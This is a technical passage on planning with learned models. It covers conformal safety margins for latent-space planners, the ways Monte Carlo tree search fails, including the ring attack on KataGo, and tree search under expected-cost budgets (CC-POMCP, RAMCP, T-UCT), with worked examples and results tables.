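Nath and colleagues use such margins in a tube planner for latent states. A network first predicts the typical size and direction of the error for each state $s$ and action $u$, as a matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$. The score of a held-out error $e$ is

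$$r=e^{\top}\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}e ,$$

which is large if the error is large by the standards of that state and action. For a total failure probability $\delta$ over $T$ steps, the planner allows $\delta/T$ at each step and takes the corresponding ranked score, $q$, as its limit. The possible errors then form an ellipsoid, $e^{\top}\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}e\le q$. A plan of ten steps with $\delta=0.05$ needs at least 199 held-out transitions, because with fewer the required rank exceeds the number of scores and the margin is infinite.

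The planner computes how these errors spread along the plan. It optimises the correction rule together with the planned actions, whereas the basic tube method fixes the rule in advance. Every state in the tube must stay inside the ellipsoid around the training data and pass a learned constraint checker. Nath and colleagues trained the checker on images that a simulator labelled as acceptable or not. They then raised its threshold until it wrongly accepted only a chosen share of the held-out images showing violations.

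They tested the planner in simulation, on 35 start and goal positions per task. The table shows the share of runs without a violation:

| Task and constraint | With tubes | Same constraints, no tubes | No constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm, forbidden joint angles | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Moving a cube, gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Moving a rope around an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 54% |

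The tubes made a large difference on two tasks but none on the arm, where checking the predicted path was enough. They added little computing time, and each decision took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds. On the rope task, the planner with tubes reached the goal in 89% of runs, while the planner without constraints always did. Nath and colleagues also moved a rope with real robot arms, but they used the planner without safety constraints.

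Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the latent states and actions stay inside their tubes for all $T$ steps. It requires the errors in operation to be exchangeable with the held-out errors, meaning their order carries no information. The error ellipsoids computed along the planned path must also cover those along the path the robot takes, and the correction rule must work for a linear approximation of the network. The probability $1-\delta$ applies only to staying inside the tubes. The constraint checker has its own error rate, so a state can stay inside its tube, pass the check and still correspond to a collision.

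### Checking the plan in physical coordinates

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) predicts in latent space but checks constraints in physical space. The task is to park a car, or a tractor with a trailer, using overhead images. One network converts predicted latent states into positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The planner then checks for collisions geometrically and, for the tractor with a trailer, also checks for jackknifing.

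The margin covers the whole path. For each of 1,000 held-out runs, Kim and colleagues divide the error at each step and coordinate by its typical size there, then keep only the largest result. The 951st smallest of these 1,000 scores sets the width of the margin at every step. A new path from the same source has a 95% probability of staying within the margin throughout, so the planner does not have to divide the 5% risk of leaving it among the steps.

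A separate check, the shield, tests each plan against the tube. It starts from a stopping manoeuvre that has already passed, then checks whether the vehicle could carry out one planned action and still stop safely, then two, and so on until the test fails. It keeps the longest sequence that passed and replaces the rest of the plan with the stopping manoeuvre. This resembles the terminal condition for the car and the wall, with a learned path and an error margin in place of an exact model. The planner improves its plan by weighted sampling, much like MPPI. It applies the shield to every sample and again to the final average, because an average of safe plans may be unsafe.

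Each of the three test settings had 96 parking scenarios. The table gives the share in which the vehicle parked without a violation:

| Planner | Car | Tractor and trailer | Car in photorealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield and error margins | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Shield without error margins | 78.1% | 72.9% | 97.9% |
| No shield | 75.0% | 60.4% | 84.4% |
| Penalty on a learned clearance estimate | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |

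With both the shield and the margins, the planner had no violations in 288 trials. When Kim and colleagues removed the margins, some violations returned in the two simpler settings. Without the shield, the tractor and trailer had violations in 34.4% of trials. The planner with a penalty did worst, with violations in 36.5% of car trials and 41.7% of trailer trials. The margins matter most for the trailer, because a small error in the angle between tractor and trailer moves the trailer's far end a long way.

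The formal guarantee is narrower than the test result. Under it, a returned plan meets the physical constraints with probability at least 95% if the vehicle carries it out without re-planning. The guarantee applies only at the end of each 0.2-second block of actions, during which the vehicle moves 0.3 m at top speed. It also assumes that the initial stopping manoeuvre passes the check, that obstacles stay still and that the network marking unsafe areas never misses one. But in the tests the vehicle re-planned after every block. One trailer manoeuvre lasted 25.4 seconds, or about 127 plans, and a failure probability of up to 5% per plan gives no useful bound for the whole manoeuvre.

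### When conditions change

Suppose an engineer calibrates the car's predicted stopping distance on dry roads and gets a 95% margin of 1 m. On a wet road, the car needs 56 m to stop from 13 m/s instead of 42 m. The prediction is 14 m too short, so the margin covers none of these stops. The theorem no longer applies because the wet-road errors do not come from the same source as the dry-road errors. A new camera, a heavier load or different lighting can invalidate a world model's margin in the same way.

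Including wet roads in the held-out data may not help either. If only 2.5% of the trips are wet, dry trips still determine the 95% margin, which then covers more than 95% of all trips while failing on every wet one. To protect the wet trips, the engineer has to calibrate a separate margin for them or choose a much smaller failure probability.

The planner can also break the condition even when the road hasn't changed. Kim and colleagues calibrated their margins on actions recorded from an expert or controller, but the planner applies them to plans it chooses itself. They point out that the guarantee doesn't hold for all candidate plans at once. If each of 1,000 candidates has a 5% chance of leaving its tube, about 50 will do so, and a planner that picks the candidate with the best prediction may favour those 50. Nath and colleagues calibrated on randomised runs with varied starts and goals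 to make the held-out data more representative, which makes the condition more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

Fresh data restores the guarantee only if the runs take place under the new conditions and follow plans like those the planner now chooses. For a 95% margin on whole paths, the engineer needs at least 19 such runs, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them.

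## Running a Monte Carlo tree search and recognising its errors

CEM and MPPI compare whole action sequences, while MCTS uses the results so far to choose which branch to simulate next. This helps it find one good sequence among thousands of bad ones. Researchers have proved that suitable versions eventually find the best action, but the proofs give little information about how long this takes. A search that stops too early can return a bad action with a high estimated value. Several typical errors arise because MCTS estimates a branch's value by averaging the results of all the simulations that passed through it.

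### One simulation in four steps

Suppose the car is 50 m from the wall at 14 m/s, and each second the planner chooses between full braking and coasting. A run earns a reward of 1 if the car stops in time and 0 if it hits the wall. Full braking from the start stops the car 1 m short of the wall, so the planner must choose it seven times in a row.

The nodes of the tree are states and its branches are actions. Selection starts at the root, which is the car's present state, and follows the tree downwards until it reaches a state that the tree doesn't yet contain. Expansion adds this state as a new node. Evaluation estimates what the new node is worth. In the original method the planner does this with a rollout, which means that it takes random actions until the run ends and records the total reward $R$. Backup then updates the visit count $n$ and the average reward $Q$ of every node on the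 path:

$$n\leftarrow n+1,\qquad Q\leftarrow Q+\frac{R-Q}{n}.$$

A rollout measures how well a random driver would do. After one second of full braking, the car can still be kept safe by braking six more times in a row, but a random driver does this in only one run out of 64. After one second of coasting, no sequence of actions can save the car. The first estimates for the two actions therefore average 1/64 and 0, although the true values are 1 and 0. The estimate for braking improves as the tree grows. Once the tree contains four seconds of braking, a rollout from there succeeds one time in eight, and more of the search's simulations follow that branch.

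When the time is up, the planner carries out the root action with the highest average or the most visits.

### The UCT rule

During selection, the search has to divide its simulations between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. UCT picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n(a)}} ,$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to the node, $n(a)$ is the number of times the search chose $a$ there, and $C$ sets the weight of the second term, the exploration bonus.

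For example, suppose $C=1$ and a node's 100 visits are split between two actions. The first has a mean of 0.6 from 90 visits, so it scores $0.6+0.23=0.83$. The second has a mean of 0.5 from 10 visits and scores $0.5+0.68=1.18$, so the search tries the second. If its mean stays at 0.5, the search tries it 35 times in a row before the first action has the higher score. With $C=0.1$, the initial scores would be 0.62 and 0.57, and the search would choose the first action. The right $C$ depends on the scale of the rewards, so designers usually tune it. In a two-player game, the search reverses the sign of the values at the opponent's nodes.

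Kocsis and Szepesvári took the rule from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. If the payouts are independent and lie between 0 and 1, and $C=\sqrt2$, the probability that a machine's true mean exceeds its score is at most $N^{-4}$, or one in a hundred million at $N=100$. This bound is not guaranteed inside a tree, because the payouts there are not independent.

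### Learned priors and value networks

AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, replaced the rollout with a value network that estimates the worth of a position directly. It also added a policy network, which gives each action a prior probability $P(a)$ before the search begins. Its successor MuZero learns its model as well. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, give MuZero's selection rule as

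$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt N}{1+n(a)},\qquad c=1.25+\ln\frac{N+19{,}653}{19{,}652}.$$

At $N=100$, $c$ is about 1.26. Suppose the policy network gives the two actions from the earlier example priors of 0.9 and 0.1. The actions then score 0.72 and 0.61, so the search stays with the first, whereas UCT switched to the second.

A good prior greatly reduces the searching needed in a game with hundreds of legal moves, but a bad one can make the search miss the right move. UCT tries every action at least once, but under this rule an untried action with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of less than 0.04 after 800 simulations, so the search may never try it.

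### Continuous actions and random outcomes

If the car can brake at any strength between 0 and 2 m/s², UCT fails. Untried actions have an infinite bonus and there is always another one, so the search never tries the same action twice. Random outcomes cause a similar problem if the next state varies continuously, because the model never generates the same state twice and the tree never grows past its first layer.

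The usual remedy is progressive widening, which limits the number of actions tried at a node to $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of visits to the node and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the limit is 10 actions after 100 visits and 100 after 10,000. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) describes double progressive widening, which limits the outcomes of each action in the same way. When an action is at its limit, the search reuses a stored outcome instead of generating a new one, choosing it with probability proportional to how often the model has produced it.

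Widening can leave out rare outcomes. If the road is wet in one out of twenty outcomes of an action, there is a 60% chance that ten stored outcomes include no wet road, in which case the search evaluates the action as if the road were always dry.

Plain widening also draws new actions uniformly, without using earlier search results. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) uses the value estimates of earlier actions to propose new ones. *A0C* (2018) combines widening with an AlphaZero-style search and a policy network for continuous actions.

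Sunberg and Kochenderfer found a subtler failure that occurs when the planner cannot observe the state directly. If observations are continuous, every simulated observation is unique, so each node below the root contains a single possible state. The search then plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after one step. For example, touching the brakes early could reveal whether a road is wet, but the search gives this test no value because it plans as if the road's condition will become known anyway. They prove that a version of the algorithm converges to this flawed plan, so running it longer does not correct the error. Their own algorithms keep many possible states at each node and weight them by how well they explain the observation. The flaw matters only where gathering information is worthwhile, and the simpler search did very well in an earlier study of motorway driving.

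### What the convergence proofs cover

Kocsis and Szepesvári's main theorem covers problems with $D$ steps, a finite number of actions and rewards between 0 and 1. If UCT multiplies its bonus by $D$, the expected error of the root's value shrinks in proportion to $\ln n/n$ after $n$ simulations, and the probability of choosing a wrong action falls to zero as a power of $n$. The exponent can be tiny because it contains the factor $(\Delta/36)^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. For $\Delta=0.1$, this factor is about eight millionths.

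In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out a gap in UCT's convergence proof, which needs large deviations from the average payout to be exponentially rare. This holds for independent payouts, but an action near the root gets its payouts from a search further down that is still changing its choices, so the payouts drift and depend on one another. Shah and colleagues restored a convergence result by using a larger bonus, proportional to $N^{1/4}/\sqrt{n(a)}$. At a million visits, $N^{1/4}$ is about 32 and UCT's $\sqrt{\ln N}$ is under 4, so the corrected rule explores far more. They observe that AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, already used a bonus that grows as a power of $N$.

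Their theorem covers models without randomness. Cömer, Blüml and colleagues (2025) extended it to random outcomes with fixed probabilities in *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions*. They also ran the search on FrozenLake, a small grid of slippery ice, where both the average loss and its spread over ten random seeds fell as simulations increased. A designer who can estimate $\Delta$ could in principle calculate how many simulations are enough, but $\Delta$ is rarely known before the search has compared the actions.

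The newest convergence proofs cover a wider range of problems. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for continuous problems with random outcomes. The error shrinks as $n^{-\zeta}$, where $n$ is the number of simulations and $\zeta$ is below one half and depends on the depth of the tree. At $\zeta=0.1$, halving the error would take 1,024 times as many simulations. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) proves convergence for a risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight, and *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) proves it for robust planning.

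### A chain of decisions that defeats UCT

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) constructs a problem that UCT takes an extremely long time to solve. The planner can leave or continue at each of $D$ decisions in a chain. Leaving at the first decision gives a reward of $1-1/D$, leaving at the second gives $1-2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search reaches the end of the chain, continuing therefore looks worse than leaving at once.

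The search continues along the chain only when the exploration bonus makes up for a difference of at least $1/D$. With $C=\sqrt2$, a node with $m$ visits therefore needs a parent with at least $e^{m/(2D^2)}$ visits before the search can finish the chain. When $D=16$, the node two steps along the chain needs at least 8,192 visits, because visits at least double with each step back towards the root. Its parent then needs at least $e^{16}$ visits, or nearly 9 million. The root needs more than $10^{7500}$, whereas trying every path would take 65,536 simulations.

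Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof and extended the result to AlphaZero's rule. With equal priors, no help from a value network and $D=20$, their inequalities still require more than $10^{100}$ simulations. (The numerical examples in the paper are larger than its formulas give, apparently because they use natural logarithms instead of base 2.)

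Few real problems are this hard for UCT. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's tests on random game trees with $B$ moves per position and depth $D$, UCT needed about $B^{D/2}$ simulations to find the right move, much like alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs at the time. But it is easy to build a milder version of the chain by accident. If the reward function penalises every second of hard braking and rewards the car only for stopping in time, braking for three seconds and then releasing the brake scores lower than never braking.

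Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer rule with a bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps remaining. This rules out extreme delays, but the search then samples the actions near the root almost evenly for a time exponential in the depth, even when one is obviously better.

### Losing lines that averages hide

Averaging causes a different error when only one of the opponent's replies wins. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies to a move, of which one wins by force and the others lead to even positions. If the search divides its simulations evenly, the move's average is about −0.03, although its true value is −1. The average approaches −1 only once nearly all the simulations go through the winning reply. In a longer winning line, the search has to concentrate its simulations on the winning reply at each of the opponent's moves.

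Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman studied such traps in chess in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (2010). A level-$k$ trap is a position in which the opponent can force a win in $k$ moves, counting both sides' moves. In about 12% of the grandmaster positions they examined after 47 half-moves, the player could move into a trap of level 5 or less. Go has few abrupt endings of this kind, which helps explain why UCT succeeded there first.

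They gave UCT as many positions to examine as an exhaustive search needs to find the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the last column should be close to −1:

| Trap in the position | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| Level 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| Level 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| Level 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

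UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but by no more than 0.01 at levels 5 and 7. To check whether it had visited the trap too rarely, Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap and allowed ten times as many positions. The value quickly fell to −1 for the level-3 trap but generally stayed above −0.15 for the deeper ones, although some runs found the level-7 win. When the trap was at level 5, UCT spent about 70% of its time below that level, following promising lines far past the point where the game was lost.

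The tree search may have missed a trap if several root actions have nearly equal values and one of those values drops suddenly when the search runs longer. An exhaustive search to depth $k+1$ finds every level-$k$ trap, so a designer can run a shallow exhaustive search alongside the tree search.

These results concern UCT without trained networks. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. A strong policy network can direct the search to the winning reply early, provided it was trained on similar positions.

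### When more search gives worse decisions

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, showed that UCT's decisions can start out good and then get worse as it searches longer. They generated artificial games in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win, and each of the remaining moves loses it with probability $\gamma$, the critical rate.

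Suppose there are two moves per position and $\gamma=1$, so that exactly one move keeps a win. The searching player chooses between a winning move and a losing one. Below each, we can calculate the share of positions that are wins for that player:

| Half-moves after the choice | Wins below the winning move | Wins below the losing move | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 |
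| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 |

The difference halves at every level and is 0.1 percentage points after ten half-moves. A search that explores evenly collects most of its evaluations from its deepest level. Its averages for the two moves therefore converge as the tree grows, even if it evaluates every position perfectly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens for $\gamma=1$ if $C$ is large enough, but for a tree of 100 nodes their bound on $C$ is about 330, far above any normal setting. In experiments, they found the effect at much lower values. They ran UCT with between 10 and 100,000 simulations on 500 games per setting, and used a chess program's evaluations to model the errors of a value function. With $\gamma=1$, decisions got worse with more search at every setting. With $\gamma=0.9$, the effect was strongest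 when there were many moves and $C$ was high, and with $\gamma=0.5$ it almost disappeared.

The games are artificial, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the effect occurs in real applications. They did find critical rates above 0.9 in 40–50% of the chess positions they sampled. Coquelin and Munos's remedy, extra exploration, helps on the chain but makes this error worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting the share of correct decisions against the number of simulations before using the planner. A falling curve shows the problem directly, but drawing it requires test cases with known answers.

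### Value-network mistakes that search does not correct

Averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. If a value network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.3, their average over 10,000 positions has a standard deviation of 0.003. If the network overrates all 10,000 by 0.3, the average is still 0.3 too high. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' theorem bounds the error by $\delta\varepsilon_0$ plus a term proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, and only the second term shrinks as the number of simulations $n$ grows. Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the largest error of the value estimates at the leaves, and $\delta$ is a number below 1 that depends on the depth of the tree.

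*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent lets KataGo build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The attack worked even when KataGo ran up to ten million simulations per move. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

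A likely explanation is that the value network rates the ring as safe until just before its capture. The moves that threaten it then look wasted for the opponent, so the search gives them few simulations and seldom reaches the capture, where the rules of the game would correct the estimate. The warning sign is an estimate that stays high no matter how long the search runs, then falls sharply within a few moves of actual play.

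KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the retrained versions by training new attackers. A new ring attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations per move. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May version, even at 65,536 simulations per move. The training helped, since the original attack had won more often against the undefended program. KataGo learned to handle particular rings better, but it still had the weakness in positions that humans find easy to play.

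The 56% rate measures what a determined attacker can achieve, and ordinary opponents seldom build such rings. A car doesn't usually face a deliberate attacker either. But a planner that handles millions of traffic situations will sometimes reach one that its value network evaluates wrongly, and longer search may not help there either.

### Learned models away from their training policy

Errors in MuZero's search can come from its learned model as well as its value estimates. MuZero trains the model to predict rewards, values and its own future action choices, without requiring it to reproduce the next state. This training is meant to make the model accurate about everything that matters for planning.

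He and colleagues tested this on balancing a pole, landing a simulated spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout, with 20 to 30 trained agents per task. They compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual total. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as the policy being evaluated moved away from the one that had collected the training data. Improving a policy means changing it, so these errors limit how far planning can improve on existing behaviour.

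MuZero still performed substantially better with search than when it sampled actions directly from its policy network. He et al. attribute part of this to the prior, which steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The gain may also come from the value network used at the leaves rather than from the model. They cite earlier work in which search at test time helped little in most tasks, even with many simulations.

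The prior therefore works much like the penalties that keep other planners near their training data. It protects less as the search grows, because under MuZero's rule the bonus of a neglected action rises with $\sqrt N$ until the search tries it. The search can then exploit the model's errors about that action. A designer can check for this by recording each plan's predicted and actual return, along with the prior of the chosen action. If the overestimate grows with the number of simulations and is largest for actions with low priors, the model is the likely cause. Running the same search with an exact simulator, where one exists, separates the model's errors from those of the value network.

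## Keeping tree search within an expected-cost budget

Suppose a delivery car can take one of two routes. The careful route earns a reward of 6 and has a crash probability of 0.02, while the fast route earns 10 and has a crash probability of 0.10. Each crash has a cost of 1, and the expected cost must stay within a budget of 0.05. UCT maximises reward alone, so the simplest approach is to subtract a fixed penalty for each crash. With a penalty of 40, the fast route scores $10-0.10\times40=6$ and the careful route scores 5.2, so UCT always takes the fast route and its expected cost is twice the budget. With a penalty of 60, the fast route scores 4 and the careful route 4.8, so UCT always takes the careful route and leaves more than half the budget unused. With a penalty of 50, both routes score 5, and the penalty does not determine how often to take each one.

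The best policy takes the fast route with probability 0.375. Its expected cost is $0.625\times0.02+0.375\times0.10=0.05$, and its expected reward is 7.5. Without randomising, the car can earn only 6 within the budget.

Another simple approach is to run UCT but skip any action whose average simulated cost exceeds the budget. The early averages come from random rollouts, which can make a safe action look dangerous. In the car-and-wall example, nearly all rollouts crash even when the first action is full braking, so the search would probably discard the only safe action. Lee, Kim and colleagues tested this approach as a baseline in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (2018). When every action exceeded the limit, the baseline chose at random. On a small version of Rocksample, in which a simulated Mars rover looks for valuable rocks, the baseline's average cost was 12.74 against a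 limit of 1.

### CC-POMCP: adjusting a price during the search

Lee and colleagues' own algorithm, CC-POMCP, searches for the right penalty while it builds the tree. They designed it for problems in which the planner can't observe the state directly, but it also works when the planner can. The penalty becomes a price $\lambda$ on cost, and the planner solves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \Big(\text{reward}(\pi)-\lambda\,\big[\text{cost}(\pi)-\Delta\big]\Big),$$

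where $\text{reward}(\pi)$ and $\text{cost}(\pi)$ are the expected totals under policy $\pi$ and $\Delta$ is the budget. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, like those that measure the effect of loosening a limit in MPC.

For the two routes, the inner maximum is the larger of $6+0.03\lambda$ and $10-0.05\lambda$. It falls to a minimum of 7.5 at $\lambda=50$ and then rises. This minimum equals the reward of the best random mixture. Lee and colleagues prove that this function of $\lambda$ is always convex and piecewise linear, so a method that moves $\lambda$ downhill can't get stuck at a worse local minimum.

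CC-POMCP stores separate averages for reward, $Q_R$, and cost, $Q_C$. Each simulation follows the actions with the highest value of $Q_R-\lambda Q_C$ plus the usual exploration bonus, then updates both averages along its path. The planner next adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\alpha_n\big(Q_C(h_0,a)-\Delta\big).$$

Here $h_0$ is the root, $a$ is the root action with the best score at the current price, and $\alpha_n$ is a step size that shrinks over time. At a price of zero, the fast route scores best, but its cost is 0.05 over budget, so the price rises. Once the price exceeds 50, the careful route scores best. Its cost is 0.03 under budget, so the price falls.

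At the right penalty per unit of cost, two or more actions have almost the same score. When search time runs out, the planner solves a small linear program that divides the probability among these actions so that their average cost matches the budget. With only one cost limit, the program has a simple closed-form solution.

In Lee and colleagues' tests, the algorithm found the best stochastic policy on a toy problem. On a version of Rocksample with more than seven million states, it kept the average cost at 0.69, under a limit of 1. They also ran it on the video game Pong, with a cost for moving the paddle away from the centre. For limits of 100, 50 and 30, the average costs were 99.9, 50.0 and 30.4. At the tightest limit, 20, the average was 25.4, about a quarter over budget. The baseline's average cost was at least 110 at all four limits.

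The Lagrange multiplier can take a long time to settle. In the two-route example, with a starting value of zero and a step size fixed at 10, it rises by 0.5 per simulation and takes 100 simulations to reach 50. Until then, the search evaluates the fast route with too small a penalty for crashes. *C-MCTS* (2023) describes the algorithm as updating the multiplier after every simulation, using the current cost estimate at the root. Lee and colleagues' convergence theorem assumes a slower procedure that resets the tree after each update.

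Using one Lagrange multiplier for the whole tree can also misdirect the search. *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024) gives an example in which a single multiplier keeps the search from exploring the best sequence of actions, because a later decision needs a different trade-off between reward and cost from the first. Its method gives each node its own multiplier. A new node starts with its parent's multiplier, then adjusts it according to the costs in its subtree.

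### RAMCP: a linear program on the finished tree

*Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) proposes RAMCP, an algorithm that does not need a Lagrange multiplier. RAMCP first builds a tree by searching for reward alone, then finds the best policy within that tree that meets the constraint. The original version limits the probability that the total reward falls below a threshold. Kurečka and colleagues apply the same method to expected cost.

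Let $y(h,a)$ be the probability that a run reaches node $h$ and takes action $a$ there, and let $hat$ be the node that follows when the outcome of $a$ is the state $t$. Without discounting, the planner solves

$$\max_{y\ge0}\ \sum_{h,a}y(h,a)\,r(h,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_a y(h_0,a)=1,\qquad \sum_{a'}y(hat,a')=\delta(t\mid h,a)\,y(h,a),\qquad \sum_{h,a}y(h,a)\,c(h,a)\le\Delta ,$$

where $\delta(t\mid h,a)$ is the probability of the outcome, and $r(h,a)$ and $c(h,a)$ are the average immediate reward and cost. The two equations distribute a total probability of 1 from the root down through the tree, and the inequality limits the expected cost. For the two routes, the solution gives the careful route a probability of 0.625 and the fast one 0.375. The planner draws its next action with these probabilities.

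If the tree contains no policy within the limit, RAMCP takes the action with the lowest known risk. The original version can also report when this happens, because it keeps an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. This bound starts at 1 and falls as simulations find successful paths.

Chatterjee and colleagues compared randomised and deterministic policies for a robot in a simulated maze, where each task could bring a reward or a penalty. With a permitted failure probability of 0.41, the randomised policy earned 1,166.8 on average and the deterministic one 645.0. In a smaller maze with a limit of 0.3, the figures were 695.8 and 107.5. Finding the deterministic policy also requires solving a mixed-integer program, which is generally harder than solving a linear one.

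The linear program can only be as accurate as the tree, and a search for reward alone rarely simulates low-cost actions that earn less reward. Suppose the search simulates the careful route only ten times. There is an 82% chance that none of these simulations crashes, in which case the linear program assigns the route zero cost. If its estimate for the fast route is correct, it chooses each route with probability 0.5, and the real expected cost is 0.06, which is over the budget.

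### Threshold UCT: a curve at every node

Kurečka and colleagues designed Threshold UCT (T-UCT) to account for cost throughout the search without committing to one price. Each node stores an estimate of its Pareto curve, the pairs of expected cost and reward for which no policy offers more reward at the same or lower cost. Random mixtures fill in the straight lines between pairs, so the node only has to store the corner points. The backup equations are

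$$P(h,a)=\text{prune}\Big(\sum_t\delta(t\mid h,a)\Big[(\gamma_c,\gamma_r)\cdot P(hat)+\big(c(h,a,t),\,r(h,a,t)\big)\Big]\Big),$$

$$P(h)=\text{prune}\Big(\bigcup_a P(h,a)\Big).$$

To compute $P(h,a)$, the planner takes the curve of each possible next node, discounts its costs and rewards by $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_r$, and adds the immediate cost and reward. For every combination of one point from each curve, it then averages the points, weighted by the probability of reaching each node. It combines the results for all actions into $P(h)$. Pruning removes every point for which some mixture of other points has no higher cost and no lower reward.

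Suppose the fast route is equally likely to be clear or icy. On a clear road, the only plan has a cost of 0 and a reward of 12. On an icy road, the car can continue, with a cost of 0.20 and a reward of 8, or take a detour, with a cost of 0.10 and a reward of 1. The fast route's curve therefore has two corner points, (0.10, 10) for continuing on ice and (0.05, 6.5) for taking the detour. At the root, the planner adds the careful route's point, (0.02, 6), and prunes (0.05, 6.5), because mixing the other two points gives an expected reward of 7.5 at the same expected cost.

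To choose an action, the planner finds the corner points whose costs are closest to the budget from below and above, $c_l$ and $c_h$. It chooses the action belonging to the more expensive point with probability

$$\sigma_h=\frac{\Delta-c_l}{c_h-c_l}=\frac{0.05-0.02}{0.10-0.02}=0.375,$$

and the action belonging to the cheaper point otherwise. If every point exceeds the budget, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If none does, it takes the action with the highest reward.

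T-UCT uses the same rule inside the tree, so its simulations concentrate on actions that matter for the current budget. During the search, it adds an exploration bonus to each point's reward and subtracts it from the point's cost, which makes rarely tried actions look better and safer. Each new node starts with the result of a rollout and the point (0, 0). The extra point keeps the search from dismissing a branch just because a rollout with random driving ended in a crash.

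If the planner doesn't know the outcome probabilities, it uses the frequencies observed in its simulations. Updating curves also takes longer than updating averages. With ten milliseconds per decision on small mazes with deadly traps, T-UCT completed an average of 324 simulations, compared with 954 for CC-POMCP and 2,580 for RAMCP.

### Why drawing the riskier action raises the budget

If the planner draws the fast route, its remaining budget rises from 0.05 to 0.10. If it draws the careful route, the budget falls to 0.02. The average is still $0.375\times0.10+0.625\times0.02=0.05$, because the planner accounted for the fast route's higher cost when it set the probabilities. If it kept a budget of 0.05 after drawing the fast route, the car would have to take the detour on ice. The expected reward would fall from 7.5 to about 6.2, and more than a third of the budget would go unused.

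The planner updates the budget again when it learns the road's condition. The point (0.10, 10) came from a plan with a cost of 0 on a clear road and 0.20 on an icy one, so these become the new budgets, and their average is again 0.10. In general, the updates satisfy

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[c(h,a,t)+\gamma_c\,\Delta'\big],$$

where $\Delta'$ is the budget after the outcome $t$, and the average uses the planner's estimated probabilities. Whenever the old budget is achievable according to the node's curve, the new one is achievable too. If the estimates are correct, applying these two properties at every step keeps the total expected cost within the original budget.

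This guarantee holds only on average. If the planner randomly picks the fast route and the car finds ice, the crash probability is 0.20, four times the original limit, yet the planner is still within its budget. Gan and Mandal's stricter constraint is meant for such histories.

T-UCT has separate rules for budgets outside the range of costs on the curve. If the budget is higher than any cost on the curve, the planner divides the surplus among the possible outcomes instead of discarding it, in case the cost estimates are too low. If the budget is below the lowest cost on the curve, the planner also sets the next budget below the achievable minimum, so it keeps choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost.

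### How the other updates can break the limit

After drawing an action, CC-POMCP updates its budget using the immediate cost and the expected cost of the actions it did not draw. For the fast route this gives a budget of 0.10, the same as in T-UCT, but the update ignores what happens next, so the budget is the same whether the road is clear or icy. In their text, Lee and colleagues describe a better method that reads the new budget from the node for the observed outcome, but the main loop in their pseudocode doesn't use it.

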